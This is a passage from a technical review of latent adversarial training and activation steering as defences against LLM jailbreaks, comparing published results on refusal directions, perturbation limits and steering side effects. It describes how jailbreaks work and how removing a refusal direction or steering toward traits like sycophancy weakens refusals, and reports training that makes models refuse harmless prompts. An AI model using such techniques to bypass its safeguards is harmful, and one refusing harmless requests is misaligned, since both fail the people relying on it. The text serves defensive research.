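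Too large a limit could also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. If the search can move a harmful prompt's hidden state into the region occupied by those of harmless prompts, training teaches the model to refuse from states that harmless prompts also produce. This would explain Chen and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-7B. Robustness improved as the length rose from 5 to 15, but beyond 15 it fell slightly and refusals of harmless prompts clearly increased. In tests by Merzouk and colleagues, standard LAT on Qwen3-8B raised refusals of harmless but alarming-looking prompts from 53 to 99 percent. The distance between harmful and harmless states might therefore be a better basis for setting the limit than the total variance.

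### Protection outside the ball

Training perturbations need not resemble real attacks to reduce their success. Fu and Wang limited CAT's perturbations to 0.05 per token. By the earlier estimate, replacing a token in Vicuna-7B with even its nearest neighbor moves the embedding more than 20 times as far. Yet CAT reduced GCG's success rate on this model from 84.6 to 12.6 percent, and that of PAIR, which rewrites requests in plausible prose, from 64.4 to 7.8 percent.

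Merzouk and colleagues went further by removing harmful requests from the training data. They used LAT to train Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements of undesirable personality traits, such as "I insult people," despite the perturbations. The success rates of direct requests and five jailbreak methods fell to near zero. The model refused 66 percent of the harmless prompts that look alarming, compared with 53 percent for the original model and 99 percent after standard LAT.

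These results weaken the objection that LAT is pointless if no prompt can produce the perturbations it trains against. Casper and colleagues used internal perturbations as a substitute for failures that developers cannot foresee, not to defend against someone who edits hidden states. A limit on the perturbations can be useful without matching what an attacker can actually cause, though what an attacker can cause still matters when comparing limits.

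### Scaling the limit to the activations

Casper and colleagues tested directly whether the limit should follow the spread of the activations. They reasoned that a plain length limit makes sense for pixels, whose values have similar distributions, but perhaps not for the coordinates of a hidden state. Their normalized version keeps ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε but adds a rescaled perturbation to the hidden state:

L(hᵢ + max(δᵢ ⊙ s, m), yᵢ).

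The vector s holds the standard deviation of each coordinate across the current batch, and m is a minimum meant to let every coordinate move a little. Taken literally, the formula would replace every negative entry of the perturbation with m. Casper and colleagues presumably meant the minimum to apply to the size of the scaling.

They compared the two limits on an image classifier (ResNet-50), a text classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) and a chat model (Llama-2-7B) and found no clear difference. Each comparison covered several values of ε, so the result does not depend on one badly chosen length.

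This is the closest thing to a direct test of geometry-aware LAT, but the scaling only partly fits the geometry. Like noise set separately for each pixel, it ignores correlations between coordinates, which full whitening would account for. Casper and colleagues perturbed the fourth of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, where massive activations are already present. If the batches included tokens with these activations, the standard deviations would have had the problem in the worked example. They also kept perturbed values within the range of values in the batch, but an extreme value would widen that range too.

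The null result could mean that the gradient search compensates for a badly shaped limit, or that the scaling never matched the relevant geometry. Casper and colleagues also normalized their random perturbations, which involve no search, and again saw no clear difference, so compensation by the search is at best a partial explanation. They judged the differences from plots of trade-offs and did not test jailbreaks, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

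Gu and colleagues instead scaled perturbations to each hidden state. Their training method, layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT), draws Gaussian noise and adjusts it so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as the hidden state's. These two numbers determine a vector's length, so the noise is exactly as long as the hidden state, and adding it turns the hidden state by roughly 45 degrees. The method thus adapts to differences in length between tokens, layers and models, but apart from the matched mean, it treats all directions alike.

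When Gu and colleagues used such noise to attack models, matching the length was essential for some of them. The average perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies rose from 886 to more than 620,000 without matching, but was 702 with it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's perplexity stayed below 8 either way. This fits the tenfold difference in length that Chen and colleagues used for Llama and Qwen.

On ordinary harmful prompts from one test set, LAPT reduced harmful replies from 62.8 to 15.7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 37.1 to 33.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gu and colleagues averaged the trained weights with the original ones to preserve general ability. The trained weights made up half of the average for Qwen but only a tenth for Llama, which may account for much of the difference. Testing whether the scaling itself helps would require training the same models on noise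 of a fixed length.

### Singular values of the embedding matrix

Instead of fitting the limit to an uneven space, a defender can make the space more even. Fu and Wang derived a reason to do this from a simplified model. A linear transformer receives N examples of an unknown linear rule and must predict the answer for a new input. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε each, and an attacker later changes the last M inputs by up to ρ each. Up to constant factors, the expected error under attack is at most

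(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant.

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε lowers the bound, and Fu and Wang use this to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against changes to the input. Very large singular values raise the bound by increasing its numerator, and very small ones raise it by decreasing its denominator.

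For example, a matrix with singular values of 1 and 1 has the same total squared stretch as one with 1.4 and 0.2. With ε = 0.5, the fraction is 1.9 for the even matrix and 60 for the uneven one. With ε = 1, it is 1.0 and 3.8, so unevenness raises the fraction much less when the radius is larger. The bound also falls if all the singular values shrink while ε stays the same, so a low bound can reflect small embeddings as well as even ones.

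Singular values also reflect the common offset, because they measure distances from the origin. The four-point example has singular values of 23.6 and 3.1, but subtracting the mean changes them to 8 and 2. A matrix can therefore have very uneven singular values just because its embeddings share an offset.

Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, adds the penalty β Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)² to the CAT objective, where the σᵢ are singular values and σ̄ is their average. They tested it on six models against six jailbreak methods, and the table gives the average success rate across those methods. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model rated the tested model's reply higher than an older reference model's, adjusted for reply length.

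| Model | Attack success, original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate, original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
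| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang concluded that ER-CAT balances robustness and usefulness better than CAT. Results on four models support this. Vicuna and Mistral were much more useful and slightly less robust than with CAT, while Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 were more robust and slightly less useful. But Llama-3.1's win rate fell 16 points with no average gain in robustness, and Gemma did slightly worse on both measures.

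The experiment also doesn't show that the penalty caused the improvements, because Fu and Wang set the safety weight α to 0.5 for CAT but 0.1 for ER-CAT. A lower weight alone should make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened in Vicuna and Mistral. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 produced no consistent trend in the two models tested. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimizer's rescaling of gradients masked the effect. A run with α = 0.1 and no penalty would separate the effects of the two changes.

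The theory also does not closely match the practice. The theorem bounds the prediction error of a linear model trained on a simplified upper bound of the real objective, but it does not show that lower singular-value spread must reduce that error. In the experiments, Fu and Wang trained the embedding matrix through LoRA, which adds a low-rank update. This update can freely change a few of the largest or smallest singular values, but it cannot even out thousands of them.

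### Directions chosen by their effect

Some methods choose perturbations by their effect on the model, without measuring total variance. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that different jailbreaks work similarly, by removing one direction in the residual stream, which they call the refusal feature. They showed that directly removing this feature approximates the worst-case perturbation. Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse even when the feature is removed. They reported much better robustness in three models, with considerably less computation than earlier adversarial training.

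The refusal feature is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, so it reflects the gap between two groups in the data rather than the data's overall covariance. Removing the feature automatically perturbs a state more when the state has a larger component along it.

Chen and colleagues argue that a single direction mostly produces direct compliance, while real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code or other languages. Their Target-free LAT searches for 64 directions at once. It scales each direction to a fixed length, adds it to the hidden states at layer 10, and measures the average change at layer 20 over eight harmful prompts. The 64 average changes form the columns of a matrix, and the search maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.

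This objective is larger when the changes are large and different from one another. Two changes of lengths 3 and 4 give a nuclear norm of 7 if they are perpendicular but 5 if they point the same way. Averaging over prompts also favors directions whose effects are consistent, since changes that vary between prompts cancel out. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts under every direction and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

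The table shows each model's average harmfulness score (0 to 100) over seven attacks and the share of harmless borderline prompts it refused.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, harm | Refused | Llama-3-8B, harm | Refused | Mistral-7B, harm | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 7.2 | 29.9% | 12.1 | 3.6% |
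| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

Target-free LAT had the lowest average harm score in all three models. Much of its lead came from its results on an attack that disguises requests as code. Without that attack, the averages for Llama-3-8B were 4.5 for targeted LAT and 3.5 for target-free LAT.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity because 64 dissimilar directions protected Qwen2.5-7B as effectively as a larger set of 512, and more effectively than a single targeted direction. This shows that most of the 512 were redundant. But the search also chose the single direction differently, so comparing the 64 dissimilar directions with 64 similar ones would better isolate the effect of diversity.

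Target-free LAT still limits its perturbations to a ball, and uneven geometry can again affect the search at layer 20. The search measures changes there by Euclidean length, so a change along a high-variance direction can count for more than a smaller change that affects the answer more. Chen and colleagues also caution that adding fixed vectors explores only straight lines around the hidden states, whereas real jailbreaks probably follow curved paths.

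One can also set the budget by the perturbation's effect. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) wanted models to answer equally well when users rephrase a question. They searched for the largest perturbation that kept the change in the model's loss on the correct answer below a limit. Training with these perturbations raised the win rate on the worst of ten paraphrases by 0.5 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

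LAT fixes the length of a perturbation and searches for the direction that changes the output most. This method instead limits the change in output and searches for the longest perturbation, so it favors directions where the model is least sensitive. If the score is 0.1a + 3b and may change by at most 1, the perturbation can be 10 along a but only 0.33 along b. This suits paraphrases, which should leave the answer unchanged, but it could miss the short perturbations in sensitive directions that matter for an attack.

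### How LAT changes the refusal direction

Adversarial training can make the geometry more uneven. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama-2-7B chat model with versions trained by latent adversarial training (LAT) at layer 4 and by adversarial training on the embeddings. They subtracted the hidden states of 100 harmless prompts from those of 100 harmful ones and measured how much of the variation in these differences each principal component explained. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

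| Model | First direction | Second direction | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Embedding training | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over many. Two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 54 percent in the original model. The direction taken from the LAT model was the most effective at suppressing refusals in all three models, but the LAT model resisted the other models' directions somewhat better than those models did.

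The evidence that LAT made the model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction is weak. The 3.5-point difference from the original model amounts to 18 requests, and the confidence intervals overlap. The advantage of embedding training is much clearer. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of internal attack. That attack requires access to the hidden states, so the experiment does not show that LAT makes text jailbreaks easier.

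LAT changes the refusal directions, which is a practical problem for shaped perturbations. A covariance or refusal direction measured before LAT can be out of date by the end of training. ReFAT and similar methods would have to recompute the direction as the weights change, and an attacker with access to the finished model could measure the new direction as easily as the defender.

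## Steering experiments and the shape of activation space

Activation steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, so the defender has to find a good direction in advance, whereas adversarial training searches for a new perturbation at every step. Uneven geometry can distort the vector while the defender builds it and can change its effect on the hidden states.

### The common offset

The simplest way to build a steering vector is to run the model on texts that show the desired behavior and average the hidden states. The result consists largely of the offset that all hidden states share. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each hidden state as

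x = αf + b + v,

where f is the direction of the behavior, α is how strongly the text shows it, b is the common offset and v is everything else. Over many texts v averages out, which leaves a mean of ᾱf + b, where ᾱ is the average of α. Mean-centring then subtracts the average hidden state of general training text, which is roughly b.

Jorgensen and colleagues built vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL and listed the vocabulary words that best matched each one. Without centring, all three vectors gave the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous." With centring, the lists included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they used vectors to trigger six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2 to 45.7 percent.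 It did not help at every layer, and a layer's anisotropy did not predict the size of the gain.

Most steering vectors need no such correction, because they are differences between two means. If one set of texts shows the behavior strongly and the other weakly, then

(ᾱ₊f + b) − (ᾱ₋f + b) = (ᾱ₊ − ᾱ₋)f.

Subtracting one mean activation from another cancels any offset they share, whatever its size, so a narrow cone alone cannot distort a difference of means. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that earlier methods based on contrasting prompts worked partly for this reason.

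In models that generate both text and images, text and image tokens occupy clearly separate regions. Yet Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found that vectors built from text pairs often steer image generation, and vice versa. In the middle layers of one such model, UniAR, text vectors had 84 percent of the effect on images that image vectors had, and image vectors had 74 percent of the effect on text that text vectors had. Each kind of token has its own offset, which cancels when one member of a pair is subtracted from the other.

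The offset still lengthens the states that receive the vector, so the defender may need a larger coefficient to turn them by the same angle.

### Uneven variance among the examples

Taking a difference of means does not cancel the effect of uneven variance. With n independent examples on each side, the random error in the difference has covariance 2Σ/n, where Σ is the covariance within each group, so the error is largest along the directions in which the data vary most. The earlier example had 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along ten directions and 0.1 along the rest. With 128 examples per side, the typical error is 1.25 along each strong direction and 0.04 along each weak one. More examples reduce this error, but they do not correct for differences in topic or style between the two sets of texts.

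Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tries to filter out such differences. It needs examples of several concepts. If μₜ is the mean hidden state for the target concept and μ_G is the average of all the concepts' means, the steering vector is

v = P(μₜ − μ_G).

The matrix P keeps only the components along k chosen directions. These are the k leading principal directions of

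A = Sₜ − r × (average of S꜀ over the other concepts).

S꜀ measures how widely the states of concept c scatter around μ_G, and r sets the weight given to the other concepts. The method therefore favors directions in which the target's states scatter widely and the other concepts' states do not.

Suppose the target's states have a scatter of 9 along a concept direction and 16 along a topic direction, and the other concepts average 1 and 20 along the same directions. With r = 1, A is 9 − 1 = 8 along the concept direction and 16 − 20 = −4 along the topic direction. Keeping only the concept direction turns a difference of (2, 3) into (2, 0). Ordinary principal component analysis of the target's states would rank the topic direction first.

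Xenos and colleagues tested this by biasing the examples, drawing about 90 percent of them from one topic. They then steered toward ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that gives each reply a single score from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and relevance. Without the projection, the bias lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. With CCS, the score under the same bias was 0.543 and the cosine similarity was 0.07. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

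On the full set of AxBench concepts, CCS scored 75 to 151 percent higher than a plain difference of means in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.84. Some of this gain came from tuning k and r for each concept; with one fixed setting, CCS scored 0.70. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.03.

Part of the improvement came from measuring from μ_G instead of a single neutral set of texts. Both baselines cancel the offset, but a neutral set has its own topics and style, and averaging over many concepts dilutes them.

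CCS also held up better in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the steered concept fell from 93 to 80 percent with CCS, and from 36 to 10 percent with a plain difference of means. The tests covered topics, personality, emotions and truthfulness, but not refusals or jailbreaks.

### What a difference of means already does

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain difference of means and changes only the examples, which come from the model's own fine-tuning data. They prove that the resulting vector points along the shortest path to the boundary between refusal and compliance. The proof assumes an elliptical cloud of activations, in which points at the same Mahalanobis distance from the center are equally common, and a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the cloud's principal directions.

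The second assumption matters a lot. If an elliptical cloud is split by a flat boundary perpendicular to a direction u, the difference between the means on either side is proportional to Σu. This difference points the same way as u if u is a principal direction. Otherwise, it tilts toward the directions in which the data vary most.

The tilt can be severe. Suppose a model refuses when the earlier score, 0.1a + 3b, passes a threshold, and its activations have a variance of 100 along a and 0.1 along b. The shortest push that raises the score is almost entirely along b, but the difference of means has 10 units along a for every 0.3 along b. Raising the score by 3 takes a push of length 1.0 in the most efficient direction and 15.8 along the difference of means.

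By Mahalanobis length, however, the order is reversed, with 3.2 for the shortest push and 2.2 for the difference of means, the minimum for any push that raises the score by 3. In an elliptical cloud, then, an accurately estimated difference of means is already a shaped perturbation, because it reflects the covariance of the data even though its formula doesn't use it. This weakens the worry that a fixed vector must point out of the region of ordinary text, though a large enough coefficient can still push the state out of it.

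Bodin and colleagues show how much the choice of examples matters for steering. They built vectors from seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant replies from each. For each vector, they measured the share of prompts on which steering at some strength could switch the model from refusal to compliance or back. In Tülu-3-8B, vectors from the three datasets used in the model's training scored between 0.92 and 0.99, and vectors from the four outside datasets scored between 0.73 and 0.98.

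The advantage probably does not come from Tülu having been trained on the data, because it was larger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.09, against 0.07 in Tülu), which has no known training overlap with any of the seven datasets. One weak outside dataset accounts for most of the gap in Tülu, and without it the averages are 0.96 and 0.94. The three training datasets may contain clearer contrasts between refusal and compliance.

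### Sharp directions

Even a well-estimated vector can contain a small component to which the model is very sensitive. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for such components by measuring curvature. They defined a loss L(v) that is low when the steering vector v makes a chosen first word likely, such as the "I" that begins many refusals. The matrix H of second derivatives of L records how quickly the slope of the loss changes in each direction. Its main part is an average of

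α²JᵀMJ,

where α is the steering strength, J is the Jacobian of the output scores, and M depends on the predicted probabilities. H is therefore closely related to the sensitivity matrix JᵀJ.

Azizi and colleagues call the 15 directions with the greatest curvature sharp. If E is a matrix with these directions as its columns, the cleaned vector is

v − EEᵀv.

They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviors, at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. The sharp component held only 1 to 5 percent of the steering vector's squared length, so removing it left a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.974 to the original. The removal cut the greatest possible curvature by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4, but the curvature along a particular vector may have fallen by more or less.

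When Azizi and colleagues steered with the sharp component alone, the model preferred the opposite of the intended word on 53 to 100 percent of inputs, depending on the condition. These figures include inputs on which the model already preferred that word without steering. With random vectors, the rate was 60 to 86 percent in most conditions. The high rates therefore do not show by themselves that sharp directions are especially harmful.

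Tests on generated text are more convincing. The cleaned vector did better than the standard one in all 25 conditions tested. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78 percent of harmful requests. A standard vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this to 36 to 44 percent, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88 to 98 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 62 percent without steering, 24 to 52 percent with the standard vector and 74 to 76 percent with the cleaned one. Each rate comes from only 50 replies, but the differences are large. In the four conditions where the standard vector had lowered refusals, the cleaned vector still did 23 to 38 points better than the standard vector with its sign reversed.

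In a check on one of the Qwen conditions, the 15 sharp directions overlapped with the 15 directions of highest variance about as little as two random sets would, with an average cosine of 0.077. This is direct evidence that variance and sensitivity can have different principal directions in a language model, so shaping or whitening with the covariance would not have singled out the directions whose removal helped.

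The sharp directions also depend partly on the behavior. When Azizi and colleagues replaced the single target word with several words on each side, the new sharp directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 with the old ones. They also estimated the curvature at a steering strength of 1, but many of their text tests used stronger steering, which could push a state past the edge of an activation plateau.

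### Straight and curved paths

Some concepts follow a curve in activation space, which a covariance matrix misses because it describes a cloud of points as an ellipsoid. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the hidden states for the days of the week form a ring, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering works better along such curves, which it calls manifolds.

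They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the hidden states at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve s through these averages. Linear steering from one average h₀ to another h₁ follows

(1 − t)h₀ + th₁

as t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering follows s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁), where u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two averages along the curve.

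On an ideal ring with a radius of 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the center, far from the state for any day. Along the straight path in the model, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, while along the curved path it moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Wurgaft and colleagues also added up how far the model's answers strayed from its usual answers along each path, and they call this total the energy.

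| Task | Energy, straight path | Energy, curved path | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, curved distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

Curved paths had 2.8 times less energy on average. The last two columns give the correlation between distances among the hidden states and distances among the model's answers. Distance along the curve was the better predictor in every task.

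Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of answers and searching for hidden states that would produce it. The search did not use the fitted curve. For the days of the week, the curve explained 77 percent of the variation along the resulting path, compared with 42 percent for a straight path. The curve therefore reflects both where ordinary states lie and how later layers use them.

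These tasks suit the method unusually well because the concepts have a known order, whereas a defender has no comparable list of stages between compliance and refusal. The two paths also start and end at the same average states, so following the curve makes a difference only if a defense stops partway.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) looked for curvature in less orderly concepts, such as power-seeking and self-awareness. Raval, Song and colleagues trained networks to compress hidden states into a few coordinates and then reconstruct the states. They divided the shortest distance between two points along the reconstructed surface by the straight-line distance between them in the compressed coordinates. Many ratios were well above 1, which they took as evidence against flat geometry. But the ratio also depends on scale. If every hidden state were three times its compressed coordinates, the space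 would be flat and every ratio would be 3.

Their steering method maps states into a space of polynomial combinations of the coordinates, moves in a straight line there and maps the result back. It outperformed straight steering on several traits in two small models. On artificial data with known curvature, it stayed up to three times closer to the data than straight steering did when the surface was strongly curved. That result supports using the method on curved data, but it does not show how curved a language model's activations are.

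### Pulling steered states back

A defender can also learn what typical hidden states look like without assuming they form an ellipsoid or a curve. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on one billion hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps.

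The correction method first rescales each coordinate of a steered state by its usual mean and standard deviation, then mixes the state half and half with Gaussian noise. A diffusion model removes the noise in about 20 steps. The noise wipes out fine detail, including some of the damage from steering, and the diffusion model fills in typical detail. Much of the intended change survives because it is large enough to remain detectable through the noise. The noise is equal in every direction of the rescaled coordinates, so it matches each coordinate's spread but ignores correlations between coordinates. The diffusion model has to account for those correlations and the rest of the geometry.

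When Luo and colleagues steered Llama-8B along 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, the correction made replies show the intended concept more strongly at a given level of fluency. In a test that steered the instruction-tuned version toward an evil character, replies were as fluent at a strength of 3.0 with the correction as at 2.0 without it. That fluency was only 34 out of 100, however, so the correction reduced the damage from strong steering but did not prevent it. Diffusion models trained with more compute gave larger gains.

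The added computation would be a problem for a chatbot. The diffusion model for Llama-8B has 3.4 billion parameters, so running it about 20 times for each token takes roughly eight times as much computation as running the language model. The diffusion model processes one token at a time, so it can be used to check whether a state is typical of web text, but not whether the state suits the conversation.

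### Is "off the manifold" measured or assumed?

Steering papers often attribute lost fluency to the vector pushing the state off the manifold, the region where ordinary states lie. The loss itself is well documented. *Why Steering Works* measured it with pairs of opposite answers to the same question. It defined preference as the log-odds of the desired answer against its opposite, and utility as the log-odds that the model would give either answer. As steering strength increased, preference rose steadily and then leveled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the vector was applied more strongly in either direction. Zeng and colleagues found that when text steering had its greatest effect, fluency was about three-quarters of normal.

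*Why Steering Works* explicitly assumes the manifold and its effect on later layers. It derives curves for preference and utility from these assumptions and shows that the curves fit the data closely. It never locates the manifold or measures a state's distance from it, so the good fit supports the shape of the curves more than the manifold explanation.

Normalization could produce similar curves without any manifold. Adding a steering vector perpendicular to the hidden state turns the hidden state by 45 degrees if the two are equally long, 72 degrees if the vector is three times as long, and 84 degrees if it is ten times as long. Each further increase in strength therefore changes the direction less. Normalization also shrinks the original content to 71, 32 and 10 percent of its former size in these three cases, so the prompt has less influence on the output. Steering vectors of this size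 are common in practice, since Luo and colleagues found that they often have to be about as long as the hidden state or longer.

Other work does measure how typical a state is, with varying success. Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of states. Their generated states were at a distance of 5.9 from real ones, compared with 6.9 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and 2.6 between two samples of real states. But states drawn from a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would also have a low distance, and Finlayson and colleagues showed that models do not process such states like real ones.

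The language model's predictions provide a better test. Luo and colleagues added noise to real hidden states, removed it with the diffusion model and put the results back into the language model. Its prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. This shows the diffusion model produces states that later layers can use, although the test started from real states, not steered ones.

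The energy that Wurgaft and colleagues measured is also a real distance, but it lies in the space of answers, and they measured it only for small, orderly tasks. For refusal, none of these studies has measured how far steering moves a state from ordinary states and shown that this distance predicts the damage when the angle and length of the push are held fixed.

### Steering as a defense

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) test whether a defense works better in different coordinates, the features of a sparse autoencoder. There are tens of thousands of these features, and only a few are active at once. The researchers ran harmful requests with and without a jailbreak wrapped around them, and compared the features at the tokens of the request itself. They kept the features that shifted consistently and ranked them by the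 median shift divided by the standard deviation. At run time, the defense, CC-Delta, shifts the top features back toward their values without the jailbreak.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the selection depend on how much each feature normally varies. But the final intervention is ordinary steering. If W is the matrix that turns features back into a hidden state, m marks the selected features and Δ holds their average shifts, then the whole procedure reduces to

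h + αW(m ⊙ Δ).

The rest cancels because the defense adds back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so CC-Delta adds the same vector to every hidden state, as a plain difference of means does.

Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta with other defenses on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained it on five attacks that wrap the request in a template, then tested it on those and on other kinds, including attacks that rewrite the request. CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than a plain difference of means in all four models, and the advantage was especially clear on attacks that were not in its training set. In 12 comparisons covering knowledge, instruction-following and fluency, it preserved the model's abilities better in 11 and equally well in one.

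The result shows that a fixed vector can be a much better defense when the defender chooses it carefully. It is not evidence that steering has to follow a curve or adapt to each state. It also does not isolate the benefit of sparse coordinates, because CC-Delta matches tokens and discards inconsistent features as well, and either step might help in the original coordinates too.

LAT made three of the four models safer than CC-Delta did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but CC-Delta preserved usefulness much better. LAT had about twice as much training data, so the comparison is not entirely even. A practical advantage of steering is that the defender can adjust its strength at any time without retraining.

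Making the push depend on the state can reduce the damage further. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used steering to counter system prompts that told a model to be dishonest or dismissive. They found a direction v of length 1 that separates good from bad behavior, and a threshold m along it. For a hidden state with a component ρ along v, one of their methods applies

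h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h otherwise,

where s is a target value typical of good behavior. A second method reflects the state across the threshold, so states just below it hardly move. Both resemble the activation capping tested in *The Assistant Axis*.

In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, these selective methods and uniform steering all restored much of the desired behavior. Uniform steering reduced general abilities the most and caused a lot of repetition in long conversations, while the selective methods caused much less repetition. The selective methods did better because they left good states unchanged, which required only one direction and one threshold, not a covariance matrix or a fitted curve. The threshold is also a weakness, since an attack that works through other directions could leave ρ above m and trigger no correction.

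### Side effects on refusals

A steering vector for one trait can unintentionally change a model's safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits with no obvious link to refusal, then tested them with harmful requests and simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait and the model, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful. Steering toward cooperation with other AI systems made them less successful, which is harder to predict from the trait's meaning.

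One simple explanation is geometric. Adding a vector v moves every state by v·r along the refusal direction r, where r has length 1. A vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.2 to r therefore moves every state 2 units toward compliance, whatever trait the vector is meant to control.

Li and colleagues found that this cosine explained at least 85 percent of the variation in the vectors' effects on one type of jailbreak in five of the six models. In the smallest model, it explained almost none. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An intervention gives stronger evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced v with

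v − (v·r)r,

which removes the overlap, the effect on attack success became consistently smaller.

Uneven variance could make such overlaps much more common. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. But steering vectors tend to lie where the data vary most. For two independent vectors with covariance Σ, the typical cosine is about

√(tr Σ²) / tr Σ,

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. In the earlier example with ten strong directions, this is 0.22, or 14 times as large. Two traits could therefore overlap substantially even if their meanings had nothing in common. Li and colleagues did not compare the overlaps with the covariance, so it is unclear how many of them arise this way and how many reflect a real connection between the traits.

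Removing the overlap protects only the refusal direction the defender has measured. In a model with a substantial second refusal direction, like the one Abbas and colleagues trained with LAT, a steering vector with no component along the first direction could still weaken refusals through the second.
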